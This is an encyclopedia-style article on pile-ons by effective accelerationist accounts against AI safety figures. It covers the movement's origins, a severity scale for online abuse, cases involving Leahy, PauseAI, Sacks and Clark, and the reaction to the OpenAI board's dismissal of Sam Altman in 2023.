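# Online pile-ons against AI safety figures by effective accelerationist accounts

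## The movement, its targets and what counts as a pile-on

Effective accelerationism (usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack") is an online movement that wants technology, especially artificial intelligence, developed as fast as possible. It began in 2022 on Twitter (now X). From the start its members mocked people who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, calling them "doomers", or "decels" if they want development slowed. Their targets have included AI safety researchers, the OpenAI board members who fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to require safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. The term "AI safety figure" covers any researcher, board member, campaigner or legislator publicly known for warning about severe risks from AI.

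Hostility on X often takes the form of a pile-on, in which many accounts direct hostile posts at one person within a short time. A pile-on can form without an organiser, so it is hard to say who is responsible.

### Origins of e/acc

The founders met in Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. Two of them, the pseudonymous accounts Beff Jezos and bayeslord, described how it happened in a Space in early 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They had been talking to five, ten, perhaps twenty people at three or four in the morning. Jezos said they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort and supplies much of the funding and staff for AI safety. The group decided to troll EA because it was popular, and a member whom Jezos remembered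 as Zesty coined the name "effective accelerationism" as a play on "effective altruism".

The quarrel therefore began before the movement had a doctrine. Bayeslord called the name a joke label and said the group had kept its explanations short, partly because busy people did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals. The vagueness also gave critics less to attack, and it still makes it hard to tell who belongs to the movement.

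Jezos announced the movement in a May 2022 tweet that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic account in The New Atlantis. In July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a more earnest text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which described life as matter that has become good at capturing energy, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that does the same for civilisation. They cited the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. From this they argued that a society adapts faster when it allows more experiments, and that heavy regulation slows adaptation by reducing variance. Fisher's theorem is about natural selection, and applying it to AI policy is an analogy. It helps explain the tone of what followed, though, because it makes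 anyone who asks for caution an obstacle to evolution. In the 2023 Space, Jezos went further and said that slowing things down and seeking control were the same goal.

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of the movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google researcher who runs the AI hardware company Extropic. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. He explained the persona in 2026 on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He said he had felt watched at Google and wanted readers to judge his ideas without asking about his rank. He had also noticed that arguments on Twitter settled at two extremes, so he deliberately exaggerated, taking the position farthest from the prevailing one and playing a character that he did not want people to confuse with his own demeanour. Long, careful tweets found few readers, he said, whereas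 he could send a hundred short ones a day. He thought of this as a "memetic war" for space in people's minds, because he believes policy follows opinion.

Investors gave the joke some credibility. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took part in the 2023 Space and said he was an "un-ironic accelerationist", though he was not sure he was a full effective accelerationist. Kevin Roose reported in *The Automation Race* (2023) that Andreessen's X profile included "e/acc" by December. By then Andreessen had also named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimist manifesto. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, also signalled support. The New Atlantis lists other sympathisers, including a co-founder of the software company Notion and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Altman jokingly replied "you cannot out-accelerate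 me" to a Jezos tweet, but that does not amount to an endorsement.

Under a strict definition, an e/acc account carries the label in its name or profile, or belongs to someone who has publicly endorsed the movement. Andreessen's and Tan's accounts meet this definition, but Altman's joke does not count as an endorsement.

### How many people belong

Nobody has counted the movement's members. Pirate Wires, defending Verdon after his unmasking, said the Jezos account had 50,000 followers, but these must include critics and journalists. Roose found hundreds of people at an e/acc party in a San Francisco nightclub in November 2023, under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die", but the musician Grimes was playing, and some may have come for reasons other than the philosophy.

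In June 2026 people in and around AI safety argued online over whether e/acc has more than a few notable members. The sceptics could name hardly anyone besides Verdon and suspected that the movement barely exists. They thought it looked large because it infuriates the people it mocks, and because journalists and documentary makers want an opponent to set against AI safety. They also suspected that some people adopt the label mainly because they enjoy trolling. Others replied that e/acc had been real but had faded. They said large meet-ups in London had stopped, though smaller ones continued under different names. One participant who identified with the movement knew many like-minded people on X who do not always use its name. Several pointed to a much bigger group in technology and finance who think AI poses little danger, want it built quickly and have never adopted a label.

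The two sides were partly counting different groups, those who use the label and those who share the policy view behind it. The label seems to have become less popular since 2023, while the policy view is common among investors and engineers. Press usage blurs the two groups. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies the label to both technology executives and anonymous posters. A study of pile-ons should count only those who use the label, since the wider count would make every investor who dislikes regulation a suspect. Even a small group can reach a large audience, though. Andreessen's firm still hosted Verdon in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a debate with the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

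### Why AI safety and effective altruism are not the same

E/acc accounts often treat "EA" and "AI safety" as a single enemy. Fortune (2023) described people who want to slow AI for humanity's sake as a favourite target of the movement. EA and AI safety do overlap. EA began with data-driven charitable giving and later took up the danger of AI, and a handful of institutional funders, some with EA roots, pay for most AI safety work.

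However, the field is older than the funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to these risks in 2005, before effective altruism had a name. EA's members also care about causes other than AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey in which at least half the respondents thought that every cause on the list deserved significant resources, and more than a third put climate change near the top.

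Many people who warn about AI have other loyalties. Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which build the technology, signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Some former effective altruists have dropped the name. Mjreard, in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, described a "tidal wave" of people who now say only that they work on AI safety. A person can also dislike e/acc without belonging to either camp. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a frequent critic of the technology industry, called the people behind e/acc "absolutely bonkers" and complained of their fanaticism.

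Even *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sets the movement against the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), which implies that EA has other factions. The distinction matters when a post calls a researcher an EA operative, because that is a claim about the person's affiliations and may be false.

### How a pile-on unfolds

Suppose a researcher posts that governments should test large AI models before release. A few hundred followers see the post, and most agree or scroll past. Then the owner of a large account reposts it with a sneering comment above it, which is called a quote post. This shows the original to a new and often hostile audience, few of whom know the earlier posts that explained it.

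Some users reply to the researcher directly. Others write quote posts, each with a further audience, and a ranking system that favours posts with many reactions can spread these further. Someone makes a meme of a sentence from the post, or of the researcher's profile picture, and leaves out the qualifications. If the researcher deletes the post, screenshots keep it in circulation and people can mock the deletion too. Finally, a newsletter or news site may report the "backlash" to readers who don't use X, though many pile-ons stop well before that.

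A purely hypothetical calculation shows how little planning this takes. If 20,000 people see the quote post and 1% of them reply, the target receives

20,000 × 0.01 = 200 replies.

Suppose 20,000 people see a quote post about a researcher and 200 of them reply. Each writes a single post, perhaps without looking at the others, and sees it as one remark among many. The researcher gets all 200 in an evening, and if one in ten is an insult, that makes 20 insults. If 200,000 people see the quote post and reply at the same rate, the researcher gets 2,000 replies, including 200 insults, without anyone having planned it.

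The number of replies is therefore some evidence of the size of the audience but almost none of coordination, which means joint action by prior agreement, instruction or payment. Evidence of coordination has to come from elsewhere, such as a message that tells people whom to attack or a record of payment. The owner of a large account who has watched followers swarm a target several times knows that the next quote post is likely to have the same effect. Posting it without asking anyone to attack is not coordination, though it may well be blameworthy.

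### From criticism to threats

The word "attack" can mean anything from a rebuttal to a death threat. The scale below ranks these kinds of conduct roughly by severity. All the examples are invented.

| Step | What it consists of | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Someone disputes what the person says or does | "This forecast ignores how slowly factories change" |
| Mockery | Someone ridicules the person or the person's views | A cartoon of the researcher hiding from a toaster |
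| Smear | Someone presents a false or baseless and damaging claim as fact | "A foreign government pays for this research", with no evidence |
| Massed abuse | Many accounts insult the person, or a few do so again and again | Scores of replies in one evening that call the researcher evil |
| Doxxing | Someone publishes the person's identity, address or other private details against their wishes | A home address under the researcher's latest post |
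| Threats | Someone states or implies an intention to do harm | A message telling the researcher to expect a visit |

These steps do not always occur in order, and a person can send a private threat without any mockery before it. Massed abuse is the only step that depends on how many people take part. One reply of "clown" is mockery, but two hundred such replies are massed abuse, even if each person posted only one. Harassment, meaning repeated or massed abuse aimed at a person rather than criticism of what the person says, starts at this step.

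The line between mockery and smear is the hardest to draw because satire relies on exaggeration. A workable test is whether an ordinary reader would take the statement as fact. Asked on Hsu's podcast what he says to a doomer at a party, Verdon joked that he first asks about an anxiety disorder, which is mockery. He later said that some people higher up exploit the goodwill of sincere believers to centralise power. That is ordinary political argument as a general charge about a movement, but it would be a smear if made against a named researcher without evidence.

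Three questions follow for every case:

1. Are the accounts identifiably e/acc? The label in a name or profile counts, as does a public endorsement by the owner. Hostility to AI safety does not, and neither does the word "decel", which anyone can pick up.
2. Was there coordination? A burst of similar posts fits a plan, but it also fits a crowd reacting to the same event.
3. Which step of the scale did the conduct reach, and whose conduct was it?

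Some posts in a pile-on may be attributable to e/acc while others are not. For example, an investor with "e/acc" in their profile might write a sarcastic quote post, and an account with no label and ten followers might send a threat an hour later. The evidence would support attributing the quote post to e/acc but not the threat, though the quote post may have led the sender of the threat to the target.

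### The case for the mockers and the case against

The best defence of the mockery is that a joke account run by anonymous engineers looks like fair satire of a well-funded lobby. AI safety advocates have wealthy backers and ask for laws that would bind everyone, and people who want to write the rules for a technology should expect ridicule from those who build it. Verdon told Hsu that when he arrived in the Bay Area every AI lab was a "doomer lab". Bayeslord traced some of the original alarm to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which bayeslord read, "super paraphrasing", as recommending predictive policing and world government. At the same time, Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor, seemed to be gaining political influence.

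The founders also saw themselves as responding to a harm. Jezos said that predictions of doom had left talented friends depressed, and that he had heard of suicides. According to The New Atlantis, he and bayeslord have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare but object to fear and the pursuit of power. Free speech was another concern. Verdon says that limits on what he could say had begun to limit what he thought, and pseudonyms let people argue without risking their jobs. Some supporters like the rudeness for its own sake. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian welcomed a strong dose of defiance. The movement has also been ridiculed. Studio Dirt quoted a Twitter user who dismissed labels like e/acc as "pronouns for tech people".

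The argument that accelerationists are the underdogs because they have less money has weakened with time, and it was never quite true of a movement with Andreessen among its patrons. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht warned accelerationists that they risk wasting "a fearsome amount of political money" through super PACs, the American campaign committees that may raise unlimited sums. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, describes both e/acc and EA as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. On that view, neither side has much claim to be the outsider.

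The strongest argument against the mockers is that a person, unlike a lobby, reads the replies. When satire targets an institution, many people and a press office absorb it, but a quote post directs it all at one researcher, who may be junior and may never have asked for a law. False claims make this worse, because a correction seldom reaches everyone who saw the meme. Verdon's own description of his method adds to the worry, because if nuance reduces views, an account that competes for views will tend to drop nuance first, including accuracy about opponents.

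Some critics have argued that contempt hurts the movement's own cause. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune, wrote that "withering contempt" for so much of society would turn people against the politics of growth. Grimes, who was friendlier to the movement, told its founders in a Twitter Space that they were "freaking people out" and driving non-profits to push for regulation.

Much of the disagreement is about whether someone who quotes a post is responsible for the replies. Defenders can say that even if two hundred people reply, each is an adult who chose to write, and that nobody could criticise a public figure if critics were responsible for what every reader did. But the person quoting the post also chose the target, knew roughly the size of their audience, and could have made the same argument without quoting a particular person.

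## Attacks on individual AI safety researchers

In 2022, soon after e/acc began, a member of an online forum popular with AI safety researchers collected 20 screenshots of tweets attacking the field. The member called many of the tweets poorly reasoned and some simply personal attacks, and thought they circulated widely among the engineers who make AI more capable.

Going by that description, the collection contained more argument than abuse. One reader saw some force in a point about revealed preferences, the idea that people's actions show their beliefs better than their words do. In another tweet, an AI ethics researcher who had decided to work on problems other than superintelligence complained about how AI safety advocates treat others. People worried about extinction had repeatedly told the researcher that this choice was negligent, and the researcher now refused to engage with superintelligence.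 The collector admitted that one more tweet was not a critique, and had included it because it showed something about the field's reputation.

Several readers doubted that the tweets mattered. One wrote that if these were typical, AI safety had unusually good publicity by Twitter's standards, since the person who collected them had gone looking for hostility. Another said that anyone could find similar tweets about Princess Diana. A third thought most of the tweets would never reach an ordinary machine learning researcher, because they looked like jokes from a small circle already arguing about effective altruism. The collector replied that some of those involved had influence, naming the writer Venkatesh Rao and the AI company Hugging Face. A reader then asked for evidence that anyone outside that circle quoted Rao.

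Criticising AI safety does not make Rao or anyone at Hugging Face an accelerationist, and the ethics researcher's complaint came from a different group of critics. The 20 tweets show that AI safety had several kinds of critics in 2022, and e/acc was at most one of them.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Time essay

Yudkowsky was mocked online long before e/acc existed. One forum commenter blamed his manner in the 2000s, which had led perhaps a dozen people to spend far too much time hating him, and said Nick Bostrom had largely avoided such ridicule despite raising similar alarms.

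Many more people heard of Yudkowsky in March 2023, when Time published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which Yudkowsky considered far too short. He wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to current systems, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He wanted a worldwide shutdown, and said that governments enforcing it should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Opponents have often shortened this to a call for bombing, leaving out the international agreement that the strikes were meant to enforce.

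The essay reached an unusually wide audience for a piece about machine learning. It came up at a White House press briefing, and one reader of a forum copy reported that a very non-technical friend had sent them the link. On the forum, some readers praised the clarity of the writing, while one put the risk of ruin at about 1% and objected to restrictive rules on AI. Others in the same community later said the essay had made them doubt Yudkowsky's judgement, and one former admirer had started jokingly asking what he was catastrophising about today.

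Some of the mockery came from people who had once learned from him. E/acc accounts had been making fun of such arguments for almost a year by then and very probably joined in, but this is an inference from their habits. The available evidence supports the conclusion that the mockery came from several camps, but establishing who led it would require dated posts from labelled accounts.

### Connor Leahy and the charge of violence

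A later dispute is much better documented. In early 2024, Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Beff Jezos on a podcast. The episode was titled *Showdown Between e/acc Leader and Doomer*, but the two men spent more than two hours talking about entropy, competition and how much order a civilisation needs, and both said afterwards that it had been a good discussion.

During the debate, Leahy argued that every society has to limit competition, and that the state's monopoly on violence backs those limits. Jezos said this was an unwise way to put it but showed no alarm. Afterward, on Twitter, he accused Leahy first of grandstanding and then of calling for violence.

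The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of Leahy's worries, took timestamped notes on the whole debate. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, he checked the accusation against the transcript and found neither a threat nor any encouragement to violence. Leahy had described the ordinary social contract, in which people agree not to use force on each other and the police enforce the agreement. But Mowshowitz thought Leahy had made a tactical mistake by giving his opponent an opening to make the accusation.

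Unlike "grandstanding", which is criticism, the charge of calling for violence is a smear, because the transcript contradicts it and a reader who had not heard the debate would take it as fact. A libertarian could reply that every law ultimately rests on force, so anyone who asks for a law is asking for violence. That is a respectable position in political philosophy, but it applies equally to speed limits, and few people who read that a man has called for violence would take it to mean that he asked for a law.

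The accuser, Jezos, founded e/acc. His posts alone do not amount to a pile-on, and it is harder to say how many of his followers joined in, because Mowshowitz examined only what Jezos posted.

Mowshowitz was just as harsh in return, saying that Jezos was reasonable in the debate but a liar and a troll on Twitter, with an expletive added. This fits Verdon's own account of playing an exaggerated character, though that does little to help the person the character accuses. One of Mowshowitz's readers feared that the AI safety side was sliding into tribal conflict too, and suggested that its members publicly correct bad arguments from their own camp. Another advised everyone to leave Twitter, and a third blamed Leahy's combative public persona for making matters worse.

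### PauseAI after the attack on Sam Altman's home

Accusations of violence returned in April 2026, this time after an actual crime. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco early on 10 April. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly then gone to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He had posted on the Discord chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that wants to halt the most advanced AI development.

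Critics of AI safety quickly linked the group to the attack. Garry Tan, one of the few people in this episode who publicly supports e/acc, called the suspect a "PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* and described the attack as the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology backed by billions. People without a known e/acc label made similar arguments. According to NonZero Newsletter, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the ideas of "the Doomers" have consequences, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

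PauseAI denied that the man had ever been a member. According to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the group said he had joined its public server two years earlier and written 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, said he had never got further in its onboarding or held any role. She was on her way to a peaceful demonstration in Washington when reporters began asking about him, and she told Goldman that she was being "really smeared".

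Whether Tan was right depends partly on what "member" means. Discord uses the word for anyone who joins a server, and in that sense Tan was right. But most readers will picture someone the group had accepted and could have expelled. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) more carefully called him "likely a Pause AI follower". It also reported that a moderator began deleting the man's messages as part of a routine ban, but stopped after realising that investigators might need them.

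The broader charge that predictions of extinction can push unstable people towards violence is criticism that deserves an answer. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but does raise the stakes, and that nobody should be surprised when an anxious young follower acts on what he hears. She could point to an incident in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported a threat by a co-founder of Stop AI, a group started by two former PauseAI activists. Elmore said she had expelled both men from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protest. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping groups that campaign for regulation together with people who want to destroy technology by force.

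AI safety figures replied within days. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed posts on X in which PauseAI condemned the attack, the researcher David Krueger said that violence would backfire, and Soares argued that it makes leaders look like cowards giving in to terrorists. The account XLR8Harder objected, fairly, that thinking violence ineffective is different from not wanting it. The account's name can be read as "accelerate harder", which suggests sympathy with e/acc, though it doesn't use that label. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He said it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that it was time to work out how to keep people from forming extremist ideas about the subject.

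Two of e/acc's best-known supporters, Marc Andreessen and Verdon, that year attacked PLZDONTKILLUS, a free month-long residency that the writer Aella had advertised for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. In comments that Clarke reproduces in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Andreessen called AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", and Verdon described the residency as a "psyop" factory, called it evil and predicted mass anxiety. Their remarks attack a movement and a programme more than Aella herself, which keeps them close to ordinary political invective, although "dark money" is a factual claim that would need evidence. Clarke mostly sides with the accelerationists but says they come across as "a little psychopathic".

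### Jack Clark and David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", was probably the most powerful person to attack an AI safety figure on X in these years. He attacked Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

On 13 October 2025 Clark published the text of a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He argued that signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems point to something complicated inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict, which he called inherently very scary. The next day Sacks quoted Clark's announcement in a post on X, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies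 they are supposed to restrain. He also mainly blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg that afternoon in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* adds that he described Anthropic as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) covers the LinkedIn co-founder's defence of the company and a rebuttal by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

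Sacks does not count as an e/acc account on the evidence. He shares the movement's dislike of regulation, and Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, referred to "accelerationists in the White House", but a journalist's description is not the same as Sacks putting the label in his profile or endorsing the movement. The press coverage was about Sacks and Anthropic, and gives no good reason to attribute any of the hostility towards Clark to e/acc. Some accounts with the label may well have joined in the replies, as they would under almost any popular post on the subject, but showing this would require going through the replies and checking the profiles.

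Sacks's post falls between criticism and smear. Anthropic does campaign for regulation, and a government official may fairly ask whether the rules it supports would burden small rivals more than itself. But Sacks also accused Clark of insincerity by calling his fear a pretext, and he offered no proof in the post. Albergotti, drawing on long experience of corporate spin, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thought this made the company hypocritical, since it builds what they fear. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic* turned the charge back on Sacks, noting that he had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies.

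Clark had the backing of a large company and its press office, which smaller organisations lack. In the same week Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also questioned the motives of groups that promote AI safety. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that such groups saw the remarks by Kwon and Sacks as an attempt to intimidate critics. In August 2026, after leaving the post of AI czar, Sacks repeated the accusation against Anthropic on the podcast he co-hosts (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). On the same podcast the investor Gavin Baker relayed a second-hand story that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Amodei, who rarely posts on X, replied on the platform.

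### Attacks in the other direction

Accelerationists have their own grievances. The best known is that Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Verdon on 1 December 2023. Its reporters had matched details that Jezos let slip with public facts about Verdon, then asked a forensic expert to compare recordings of the two. The expert found that Jezos's voice was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon's than anyone else's. Verdon confirmed the same day that he was Jezos, and also promoted his company.

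Forbes argued that Verdon's growing influence made his name a matter of public interest. It denied that publishing his name was doxxing, a word it reserved for the malicious release of details such as addresses and phone numbers. Pirate Wires called it doxxing, said that Verdon had given his interview under "extreme emotional duress", and asked why a man with an early-stage start-up was dangerous enough to expose. An X user accused the magazine of doxxing in a proposed Community Note, a correction that other users can vote to display under a post (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). Deana reported a backlash against Forbes in the Boys Club newsletter.

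Under the broader definition, which covers revealing a person's name as well as their address, Forbes doxxed Verdon, even if the public interest may have justified it. Forbes made the decision, and nothing suggests that AI safety figures were involved.

People on the safety side have also been abusive. The co-founder of one AI start-up complained that a prominent effective altruist had called them a "sellout and traitor" on X for founding it. Another effective altruist replied that the tweet was unreasonable and that its author did not speak for the movement.

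The quarrel between effective altruists and the philosopher Émile Torres, one of their harshest critics, has lasted longer and is much less clear-cut. In November 2022 someone using the name Mark Fuentes published an article that accused Torres of harassing a philosophy professor and a writer, opening new accounts after the professor blocked the old one, and distorting the views of several scholars. It reproduced messages in which the writer said she was frightened and asked Torres to stop.

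Torres, in *The "Mark Fuentes" Article Is Libelous*, denies the harassment and says the article rearranges years-old screenshots, leaves out context, and relies on people with a history of trolling. Torres also alleges that effective altruists coordinated a campaign that included threats of violence from anonymous accounts. The main evidence is that screenshots in an earlier article, published under another pseudonym, matched some from an effective altruism forum pixel for pixel. Torres uses this match and some coincidences of timing to suggest who wrote both articles. But one person could have copied another's images, so the match does not establish who wrote either article or whether anyone planned a campaign. Fuentes condemned threats and denied ever contacting Torres. The dispute has no visible connection with e/acc.

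### What case records leave out

The people in these cases are nearly all well known. Journalists write about a White House official who attacks the co-founder of Anthropic, and seldom about a doctoral student who gets 50 insults on a Tuesday night. Some invented numbers show how badly this can distort the picture. Suppose that pile-ons hit 10 famous researchers and 100 junior ones in a year, and that the press reports 90% of the famous cases and 2% of the junior ones. The published record would then contain

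10 × 0.90 = 9 famous targets and 100 × 0.02 = 2 junior targets,

although junior researchers had suffered ten times as many pile-ons.

Posts also disappear. Birdwatch Archive warns that it can no longer reliably display the tweets its notes refer to. The account that Torres remembers as the source of several threats no longer exists, and Torres does not know whether its owner deleted it or Twitter banned it. The worst messages may be the most likely to disappear, because platforms remove them and senders have reason to delete them, so a collection of surviving posts could make the abuse look milder than it was. Selection can also exaggerate the abuse, because someone who collects hostile posts to make a point will leave out the dull and civil ones.

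Individual cases, however many, can't show how often people who post about AI risk are abused for it. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many people post about AI risk and how often, and counting both the posts that draw abuse and the many that don't.

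## The OpenAI board members after November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, and their duty to its mission of benefiting humanity came before any duty to investors. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, got one minute's warning, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*. By Monday 505 of 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned.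 Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the board.

### The reaction, day by day

The board did not explain in the announcement what Altman had been less than candid about, so many people on X assumed that the cautious side of the company had removed him for moving too fast. One lawyer called the news a "huge L" (loss) for "the e/acc nerds".

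By Saturday the anger had turned on the directors. Mowshowitz wrote that nearly all the investors, founders and financiers on the platform condemned the board, and that many predicted the affair would permanently discredit effective altruism and AI safety. Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that afternoon. Andreessen also reposted a thread that led back to Matt Parlmer, the founder of General Fabrication, who told "doomer people" that they had wasted their shot on a "ridiculous stunt" and would now be unwelcome in polite company. The Beff Jezos account replied to Parlmer that this had always been the plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." It advised followers to make sure their own boards were friendly to e/acc.

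David Sacks, then a venture capitalist with no government post, made more practical demands. He wanted Altman reinstated, the board replaced by founders and investors with money at stake, and the non-profit turned into an ordinary company.

OpenAI's staff mostly showed their feelings by praising Altman. He tweeted that he loved the team, and many replied with hearts. On Sunday he visited the office and posted a picture of himself with a guest pass, while the board looked for another chief executive. It chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, who had publicly argued for slowing AI development.

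On Monday morning Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and Altman reposted this with three heart emojis. In the staff letter, which appeared the same day, employees told the board that it lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. The critics included an AI safety figure, Jan Leike, who also thought the board should resign. He and Sutskever led the company's research on controlling very advanced AI.

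Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. In *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) quoted the post and compared the affair with the collapse a year earlier of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed.

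From Tuesday, attention centred on Toner. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had tried to push her off the board over an academic paper that he thought criticised OpenAI and flattered its competitor Anthropic. In Australia, where Toner comes from, Capital Brief's *I love you all (except for you)* presented the crisis as a fight between effective altruism and e/acc, and congratulated another news site on finding out which school she attended. Business Insider India's *Bedrock exec questions, without evidence, if a former OpenAI board member is* (2023) reported that Toner and McCauley "faced intense social media backlash", but did not give numbers or name any accounts.

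Of these speakers, only Jezos and Andreessen count as e/acc accounts. Andreessen's repost does not make Parlmer an accelerationist, and the available evidence does not show that Sacks or Armstrong had endorsed the movement. Roberts was a journalist, and the employees had their own reasons to be angry, since their jobs and a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion were at risk. The e/acc posts that Lichtenberg quoted attack "EAs" and "Doomers" as a group without naming any director. But the board had only four people, two of them known for their EA ties, so readers could easily work out whom Jezos meant.

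### The claim of an effective altruist coup

The coup story was partly true. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, and McCauley was on the board of one of its main British organisations. The directors also encouraged the idea that they were acting on principle. Their statement emphasised the non-profit's mission, and Sutskever told staff that the board had done its duty to that mission. Several news reports that weekend pointed to worries about safety. It was reasonable to guess on Saturday that effective altruists had removed Altman to slow AI down.

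The belief that Altman was dismissed over safety became less reasonable within two days. An OpenAI executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job and that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

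Later evidence contradicts the idea that effective altruists had long planned Altman's removal. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* summarises Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Sutskever, a director, had co-founded OpenAI rather than joining it from effective altruism. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and recommended termination. Many of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked for the memo, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo.

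The directors also had specific complaints. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, describes one from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This complaint is about both honesty and safety, which is one reason the two explanations have been hard to separate.

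Those who believe the dismissal was a coup can cite the board's discussions the following weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees worried about safety. Sutskever remembered Toner as the director most in favour. She replied on X that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic, and that he was wrong to recall the other directors as supporting a merger. At the trial in 2026 she testified that she had thought it "an option worth considering" among several difficult ones, according to Lopatto (2026), reporting for The Verge. This is compatible with her post, since considering a merger does not mean supporting it. The merger would have put a more cautious company in charge, which may have appealed to directors with EA ties. But the talks began after the dismissal and soon failed, so they are weak evidence of why the board acted.

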